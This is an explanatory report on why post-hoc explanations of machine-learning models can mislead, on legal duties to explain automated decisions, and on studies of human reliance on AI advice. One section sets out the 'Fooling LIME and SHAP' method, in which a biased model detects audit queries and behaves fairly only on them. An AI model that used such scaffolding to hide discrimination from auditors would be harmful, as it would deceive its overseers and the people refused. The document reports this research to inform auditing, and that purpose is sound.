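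Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study by Liu and co-authors that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. Such values do not justify that inference. Bilodeau and colleagues propose rerunning the model many times with different inputs instead. In their example, the output cannot change faster than the inputs, and an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in the ten pixels of a watermark can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For a single input, their formula gives a detection rate above 90% after five runs.

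*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs carry overlapping information, as income and rent might, no ranking of them from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It also reports that the "most important feature" changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same explanation method, SHAP, to different models that make the same predictions, and finds that the explanations still differ. Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore refuse the same person and each truthfully report a different main reason.

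### Explanations that disagree

Explanation methods also disagree about the same model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and in the applicant's favour in another.

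Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the inputs identically and negative when the rankings tend to run in opposite directions. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. On images, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of a picture, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored pixels.

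In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 practitioners who said they had met such disagreements at work how they resolved them. Half used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no answer. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. When shown conflicting explanations, participants often chose the one that matched their intuition. That habit would make it hard to learn from an explanation that a model is using something it shouldn't.

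*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these conflicts are not real, since a gradient and a SHAP value measure different things and shouldn't be expected to match. The paper advises checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, then comparing their baselines and how they treat missing inputs, and then measuring the error in each approximation. A conflict counts as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after all three checks. Some conflicts are just noise. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. A data scientist can take these differences into account, but an applicant who receives only a list of reasons can't tell which question they answer.

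*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. *XALIGN* (2026) does not change the model and treats a conflict between methods as a sign that an analyst should look more closely. The second approach seems safer, because methods can agree and still mislead. If Model A multiplies its two inputs, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both credit income and the job with 0.5 each, and neither shows that losing the income would take the score to 0.

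### Hiding a model that discriminates

A dishonest lender can exploit the fact that LIME and SHAP explain a model using altered records, many of which don't resemble any real person's. Random noise might produce a record with 2.7 prior offences, for example. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that detect such records and behave well only on them.

Each of their models has three parts. A biased model handles real cases. In the COMPAS version, it predicts high risk for every African American defendant and low risk for everyone else. A harmless model uses a decoy input, such as an invented feature uncorrelated with race. A detector, trained on real and altered records, selects which of the two models' outputs to return. The table shows how often the decoy displaced the sensitive input (race in the first two datasets, gender in the third) from the top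 of the explanation. The last column shows how often a model built to fool SHAP still gave the same decision as the biased model on held-out cases.

| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Biased decisions kept (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME still made all the biased decisions. SHAP was harder to fool, and with two decoys the attack succeeded in only 67% of COMPAS cases. The attacker also has to know which method the auditor will use, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Keeping the method secret therefore gives the auditor some protection, though Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME too.

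Two later papers respond to the attack. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes combining the two methods to resist it, and *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats the experimental setup to support its claim that a new explainer is invulnerable. Both are developers' proposals aimed at a known attack, and a lender could design another. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that an owner can make an unfair model look fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model. The review adds that auditing explanations can still be useful, but no such audit is guaranteed to catch a dishonest owner.

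### Heat maps that ignore the model

For an X-ray or photograph, the explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. A map that highlights the lungs looks reassuring. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the model's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and in a second test they trained a model on images with shuffled labels. A faithful map should change a great deal in both tests.

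When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a model's layers, the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were scrambled. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. The positive and negative signs in its maps soon became jumbled, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so a person might not notice that the model could no longer recognise birds.

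*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Researchers still use the original version of the test to find faults in explanation methods. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals after the classifier and the last feature block were randomised, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a correlation of about 1.00 for a new method, SplitLRP, so its maps barely depended on the randomised layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises the idea into a statistical test that compares any finding about a trained network with the result of the same analysis on a randomised one.

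Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights. It might still highlight the wrong part of the lung.

### Many true answers to "what should I change?"

A counterfactual explanation is a statement such as "you would have been approved with $4,000 more in income." A program finds one by searching for a record close to the applicant's that gets a different result. The lender can check such a statement by rerunning the model, so it avoids the problem with Models A and B.

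But several counterfactuals can be true at once. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least $30,000. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $2,000 scores $26,000. She would qualify with $4,000 more in income, with $2,000 less debt, or with $2,000 more in income and $1,000 less debt. If "closest" means the fewest dollars, the lender should tell her to pay off her debts. But it could also mean the easiest change for her, which depends on circumstances the model has no data on.

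Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data, which has 20 inputs. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from one model, fewer than half worked on a second model that had made the same decision. An applicant who spends a year following the lender's advice could therefore be refused again if the lender has replaced its model.

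### When the explainer has something to gain

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative settings, where everyone wants the system to work well, and adversarial ones, where those giving and receiving the explanation want different things. For example, a bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to choose an explanation that gives her little to challenge.

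The bank can also do this without Slack's hidden detector, by choosing between LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, adjusting their settings, picking among equally accurate models, or selecting the baseline data. The choice of baseline alone can remove an awkward reason. If the bank compares a refused woman only with other women, SHAP gives her sex exactly zero credit, because replacing her sex with theirs changes nothing. In an artificial example with two groups, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all of the credit from one input to another just by changing the baseline. On medical data, they found it hard to tell the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy from those of a model trained on random labels.

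The bank could defend each of these choices. Bordt and colleagues argue that nobody could show it had chosen wrongly, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. They conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. Slack's experiment suggests that she should use realistic records, since a rigged model may make fair decisions on unrealistic ones. Bordt and colleagues recommend that the examiner choose the dataset herself.

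Bordt and colleagues' argument applies better to regulators than to applicants. An applicant refused by a bank usually can't run its model, so a true counterfactual gives her at least one fact about the model that she didn't have, though it doesn't tell her what the bank left out. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

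### Explanations as leads

Post-hoc explanation methods are easier to defend when the reader can check the explanation and wants to know if it is wrong. Bordt and colleagues accept them for debugging and scientific discovery, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as one of several ways to test a model. For example, a developer whose saliency map highlights the word "portable" on a chest X-ray can cover the word, rerun the model and see whether the diagnosis changes. She might never have thought to test the word without the map, and if the diagnosis doesn't change, she has lost a few minutes.

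*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews examples where SHAP gives misleading scores, and argues that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many scientific publications that rely on it. Some researchers have suggested asking domain experts to confirm SHAP's results, but an expert may approve a ranking because she expected it. A biologist can reasonably use SHAP to decide which of 500 genes to test first. If she publishes the ranking without doing the tests, it describes her model and its baseline but may show nothing about the disease.

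## What must a decision-maker be able to explain by law?

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because software at the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide what else she was entitled to know.

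Her claim relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can ask the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process her data) for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court ruled that the controller must explain to her the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand the explanation and tell which of her data the software used. Having a complicated model doesn't exempt a controller from this duty.

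### Why a formula is not enough

A court in Vienna had asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to provide the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

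The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step can satisfy the duty on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. People need the explanation because they can't contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

In the benefit claim, the agency would fail this test if it sent the applicant the language model's weights or the 900-page trace. A one-page summary would be much more likely to pass. But the judgment concerned a credit score, so it doesn't settle how much an agency must explain about a language model that read the file.

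The controller doesn't need an interpretable model. The Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A lender can find this out by rerunning an opaque model with altered inputs. SHAP values would be a poor substitute because they don't reliably show how changing one input would change the result.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. Rudin's example of an explanation that wrongly cites race would not meet that requirement. But the customer may have no way to discover that an explanation is unfaithful. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to verify the explanation, and warned that companies could otherwise give false information. The Court of Justice replied that she can check her personal data under another part of Article 15. It also required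 the agency to explain why the good score it had sent her differed from the profile behind the refusal. It did not give her a general right to the material she would need to test the explanation.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

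This arrangement partly makes up for the customer's inability to test the explanation, since an authority that holds the formula can compare it with what the company told her. The authority could also recalculate a score with one answer corrected, as Glenn Rodríguez needed in New York. But somebody has to bring a case first, and the case can take years. The Austrian customer won a final ruling in October 2019. The city authority that had to enforce it then decided that the agency had told her enough, although the agency had told her nothing new, and she had to go back to court.

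### When a person signs the decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so a benefit claimant's right to a human review may depend on it.

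The Court of Justice has made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Its 2023 ruling in SCHUFA concerned a German credit agency whose scores lenders used. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, producing a score already counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The credit agency therefore can't avoid the rule by saying that the lender made the decision.

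The benefit agency runs its own software and has a caseworker sign the letter, so the SCHUFA ruling does not directly cover its case. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 require more than token human involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If the caseworker signs without opening the file, the decision probably still counts as solely automated. If she reads the physiotherapist's letter and reaches her own conclusion, Article 22 probably does not apply, and the applicant may also lose her right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

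Article 22 also prohibits basing a solely automated decision on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Medical records are health data, so the agency would need one of these grounds before it could let software alone refuse the claim.

### The argument about a "right to explanation"

Legal scholars had argued since 2016 about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision after the fact. Only recital 71 mentions the second kind of explanation, and recitals, the introductory statements of an EU law, are not binding by themselves. Lawmakers had considered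 putting such a right into the binding text but left it out. On this reading, Article 15(1)(h) entitled people only to general information about the system.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated so neatly, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can often work out why it produced a particular result. This is true of the benefit agency's points table, but knowing in general how a language model works would not tell anyone why it extracted "200 metres".

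The Court of Justice reached the same conclusion as Selbst and Powles, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result of the decision. The judges used recital 71, which is not itself binding, to interpret the article. A controller can therefore no longer argue that the right does not exist, though it can still dispute whether its decision was automated and how much detail is enough.

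The judgment does not answer a different objection, which Edwards and Veale (2017) raised in *Slave to the Algorithm?* They argued that even if a right to explanation existed, it probably wouldn't give people the remedy they want. Individuals would have to enforce it, and they rarely have the time or expertise to fight a company. The available explanation methods are also often poorly suited to people's complaints. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that organisations must meet even if nobody complains, such as assessing a system's impact before using it. The Austrian customer spent years in court over a €10 contract, which supports their point about individuals, although her case also produced a rule that other people can use.

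### Plans to change Article 22

Article 22 has not yet changed, but the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be treated as a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, moved back towards the existing structure. An explanatory note in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise from April that keeps the prohibition.

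The compromise would still help companies that rely on the contract exception. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May would let a company automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Today a loan applicant can argue that automation was not "necessary" for the contract because a bank employee could have read her application. The change would remove that argument. Under the draft, a company that has several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one.

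The same draft would let a company refuse a request for access, which is how people obtain explanations, if the company can demonstrate that the person making it has an abusive intention. One of the draft's examples is a request made to harm court proceedings. A bank in a lawsuit might try to use this against an applicant who asked for an explanation to contest her rejection.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament should settle its own position in February (Tomas Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only then (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). The original wording of Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

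### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including software for assessing people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds and uses its own benefits software would be both provider and deployer.

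Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run, so that people can trace problems and monitor the system. The provider can meet this duty without explaining any decision. A log could show only that the software received a file at 10:14 and returned "refuse" at 10:16. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Disability appeals can take years, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence of the misread walking distance before anyone heard the applicant's appeal.

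Under Article 13, the provider must give the deployer a system transparent enough to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Neither article specifies a type of model or an explanation method. A provider could try to comply with a readable points table, or with an opaque model and a SHAP display, but a display that misleads the caseworker would not help her interpret the output.

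Unlike these duties, Article 86 of the AI Act gives the applicant a right of her own. She can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need only be based on the system's output, so she keeps this right even when a caseworker has seriously reviewed the file. Article 86 therefore covers many people who fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

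The agency probably could not keep its extraction step out of the high-risk class. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and recital 53 gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which fairly describes that step. However, the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health. A supplier who sold the extraction module separately might still try to claim the exemption.

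Most of these duties do not apply yet. McGinley (2026) reports in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* that the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, employment and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products that other EU laws regulate. The EU adopted this part of the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Article 86 is among the Act's remedies, separate from the duties in Articles 12 to 14, but it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

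### Credit refusals in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15(1)(h), but it has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so having an employee sign off does not remove it.

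The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car counted heavily against her, the lender must tell her so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time, or how many more years would have been enough.

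The commentary also describes how to choose reasons when a lender uses a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose she gets 10 points for time in her job and 20 for her level of debt:

| | Applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
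| Time in job | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Debt | 20 | 26 | 30 |

She is 8 points behind applicants who barely qualified on her job and 6 behind on debt, so her job is the main reason under that comparison. Compared with all applicants, she is 5 points behind on her job and 10 behind on debt, which makes debt the main reason. The lender is allowed to use either comparison. With only two factors, it would probably report both, but the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. On a scorecard with twenty factors, the choice of comparison can therefore affect which reasons the lender gives her.

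For a scorecard that adds up points, each of these gaps is exactly the factor's SHAP value, with the comparison group as the baseline. Regulation B therefore already lets lenders choose the baseline, a freedom that Bordt and colleagues criticised. The commentary allows other methods if they produce substantially similar results. A lender with an opaque model can run SHAP against the same groups, but if the model doesn't add up points, it is much harder to show that the result is a principal reason in the sense the regulation intends.

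The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, concludes in Circular 2022-03 that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the bureau adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations. In Circular 2023-03, it warns lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

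The circulars interpret the law and do not bind lenders by themselves. The bureau can easily withdraw its guidance, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in effect before citing it. The requirement of specific and accurate reasons would apply without either circular, because it comes from the statute, the regulation and its commentary.

### Sentencing in Wisconsin

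American defendants have weaker rights to an explanation than people who are denied credit. In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, the risk tool with secret weights. He argued that he could not dispute a score's accuracy without knowing how the company calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record and that this was sufficient.

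That answer would not have helped Rodríguez, who had found a wrongly ticked box on his form but still couldn't tell whether it mattered. The Vienna and Wisconsin courts faced nearly the same problem, in which a person wanted to know how a secret formula had been applied to them. In Europe the company must now explain the procedure and, if necessary, show the secret to an authority or court, while in Wisconsin nobody has to disclose the formula.

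The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must warn the judge about the score's weaknesses, including the secrecy of the weights. These rules require the judge to explain the sentence, but they don't require an explanation of how the tool produced the score. They are also hard to enforce, because a judge who was swayed by a high score can sincerely cite the defendant's record and the seriousness of the crime instead.

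### Consumers, banks and doctors

Some American states have recently gone further for consumers. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, applies when a company profiles someone to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The consumer can question the result, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, learn what she could have done to get a different decision. She can also review the data used and, if they were wrong, have them corrected and the decision reconsidered. Both Rodríguez and the benefit applicant lacked this remedy. But the law doesn't cover government agencies, and it exempts much of the data banks hold.

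California's rules on automated decision-making cover companies' decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and health care. Companies that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. Consumers can ask how the technology processed their information and how its output was used in the decision. The rules do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output also considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is clearer than the GDPR's, which depends on whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing. A caseworker too hurried to consider other information would not meet California's test.

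Bank supervisors want explanations for the people who review a bank's models, and a refused applicant has no right to see the reviews or the documentation behind them. In 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning that informed people who did not build a model should examine its assumptions and limits. The documentation should let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works. A bank can meet much of this guidance for an opaque model by testing it thoroughly, as London would recommend, but reviewers can question a model's assumptions more easily if they can read them.

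Whether clinical software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether doctors can review its recommendations. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and its maker must intend doctors to be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance in January 2026, but the review condition comes from the statute.

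A maker could meet that condition with a readable score and a list of the patient's values. An opaque model with a post-hoc explanation is a harder case, because a doctor who sees that "blood pressure" contributed 0.3 to a warning still can't tell whether the warning is justified. Failing the condition does not ban the product, but the maker may have to go through the FDA's process for medical devices, where it can offer evidence that the software works. So US law accepts validation where a doctor can't review the reasons, which is close to London's position.

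### What would satisfy each duty

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helps in comparing these rules. It proposes that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that its intended users should understand these explanations, that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached its outputs, and that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. The principles treat being understandable and being accurate as separate requirements for an explanation.

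The GDPR and Regulation B require accurate reasons, but neither obliges the organisation to tell an applicant that her case was unlike those the model was trained on. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to NIST's principle about limits, but the provider gives this information to the deployer, not the applicant.

The table compares what would satisfy each rule. Courts have tested few of these questions, so several of the answers are interpretations.

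| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Is an interpretable model enough? | Is a post-hoc reason enough? | Is a record enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller owes the person an explanation of an automated decision | Yes, if the controller explains it simply | Yes, if it describes the procedure actually applied | No |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider must build in automatic logging | No, it still needs logs | No | Yes |
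| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider owes the deployer usable output and instructions | Only with instructions | Only with instructions, and if it helps the deployer interpret the output | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider must let the deployer's staff understand, override and stop the system | Only with those controls | Only with those controls | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer owes the affected person the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, if the deployer also explains the AI's role | Probably, if it is accurate and covers the AI's role | No |
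| Regulation B | Lender owes the applicant specific principal reasons | Yes, if the lender states the reasons | Yes, if the lender can show it is accurate | No |
| State v. Loomis | Judge owes the defendant independent reasons for the sentence | Not required, and not enough | No, the reasons must be the judge's own | No |
| Minnesota privacy law | Company owes the consumer the reason and, where feasible, what would change the result | Yes, if the company states both | Yes, if it covers both | No |
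| California rules | Company owes the consumer an account of how the technology processed her data and how its output was used | Yes, with an account of how the company used the output | Probably, with the same account | No |
| SR 11-7 | Bank should show supervisors that independent reviewers can challenge its models | Only with testing and documentation | Only as part of the testing | No |
| FDA exclusion | Maker must let doctors review the basis of a recommendation, or lose the exclusion | Yes, if the other conditions hold | Doubtful | No |
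| NIST's principles | Voluntary guidance for developers | Only if users understand it and the system stays within its limits | Only if it is also accurate and the system stays within its limits | No |

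## Do explanations help people decide better?

An agency that keeps a caseworker in charge of its software assumes that she will accept good advice and reject bad advice. Showing her the software's reasons should help, because a bad reason can alert her to a bad recommendation. The AI Act's rules on human oversight depend partly on this assumption, as does Rudin's hope that judges with a readable score will notice what it leaves out. Researchers have tested the assumption with online workers and doctors, and the results are mostly discouraging.

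### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. To measure both, researchers give people cases with known answers, offer advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often people follow the right advice and the wrong advice.

Overall accuracy can hide a change in both. Suppose software recommends award or refusal in 100 claims and is right about 80 of them. The caseworker sees no reasons at first, and later sees an explanation with each recommendation:

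| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 8 | 70 + 12 = 82 |
| Explanation | 76 | 14 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

In this invented example, the explanations make her agree with the software more often without making her more accurate. If the software were right about 95 claims, the same increase in agreement would probably raise her accuracy, and researchers might conclude that the explanations had improved her judgement.

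When the answer is a number, such as a price, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a model's estimate of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

These measures count any use of wrong advice as a failure, even if the person had good reason to trust it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, therefore distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible policy. A caseworker who trusts a tool with a 99% success rate will sometimes follow wrong advice, which is over-reliance when graded by outcome but reasonable when graded by strategy.

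### A readable formula and a flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested interpretable models in four experiments, in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about each flat or eight. The shorter version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, except for one unusual flat for which the two formulas gave different predictions.

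People who saw the short formula were the best at predicting their model's output, so they understood it better. But on ordinary flats, they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model without its formula followed theirs. In the first two experiments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model.

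The study also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's estimate, which was far too high. People who saw the formula were worse at correcting this error than people who didn't, even though the formula showed where the $700,000 came from.

The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth. In the third, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at catching the error. In the fourth, the formula made them worse again unless a message warned them that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself. The warning's effect fits this account but doesn't prove it.

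The formula helped the researchers, who saw from it that the model overvalued bathrooms and used this to design the misleading flats. An auditor with time to study a points table could find its weak spots in the same way, even if a caseworker using it all day would miss them.

### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful, the AI was much more accurate than the people. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would therefore have looked like a success. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone spotted them 87.0% of the time.

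Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was either highlighted words chosen by LIME or a passage chosen by a person. For logic questions, it was a short written argument.

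On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights for the AI's answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, right or wrong. On book reviews, though, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and may have learned to distrust the AI.

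The team also tried showing the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. In the beer group, 70% of those shown passages chosen by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those shown only its confidence. Asking staff whether they like a tool's explanations would therefore be a poor way to find out whether the explanations work.

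*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in that experiment was correct. Anything that made participants agree with the advice more often would also have made them more accurate, so the experiment could not test whether explanations helped anyone recognise bad advice.

### Doctors and biased advice

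In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They assessed two patients unaided, three with a standard AI model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions that influenced the model.

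Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with AI advice.

| | Advice only | Advice and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

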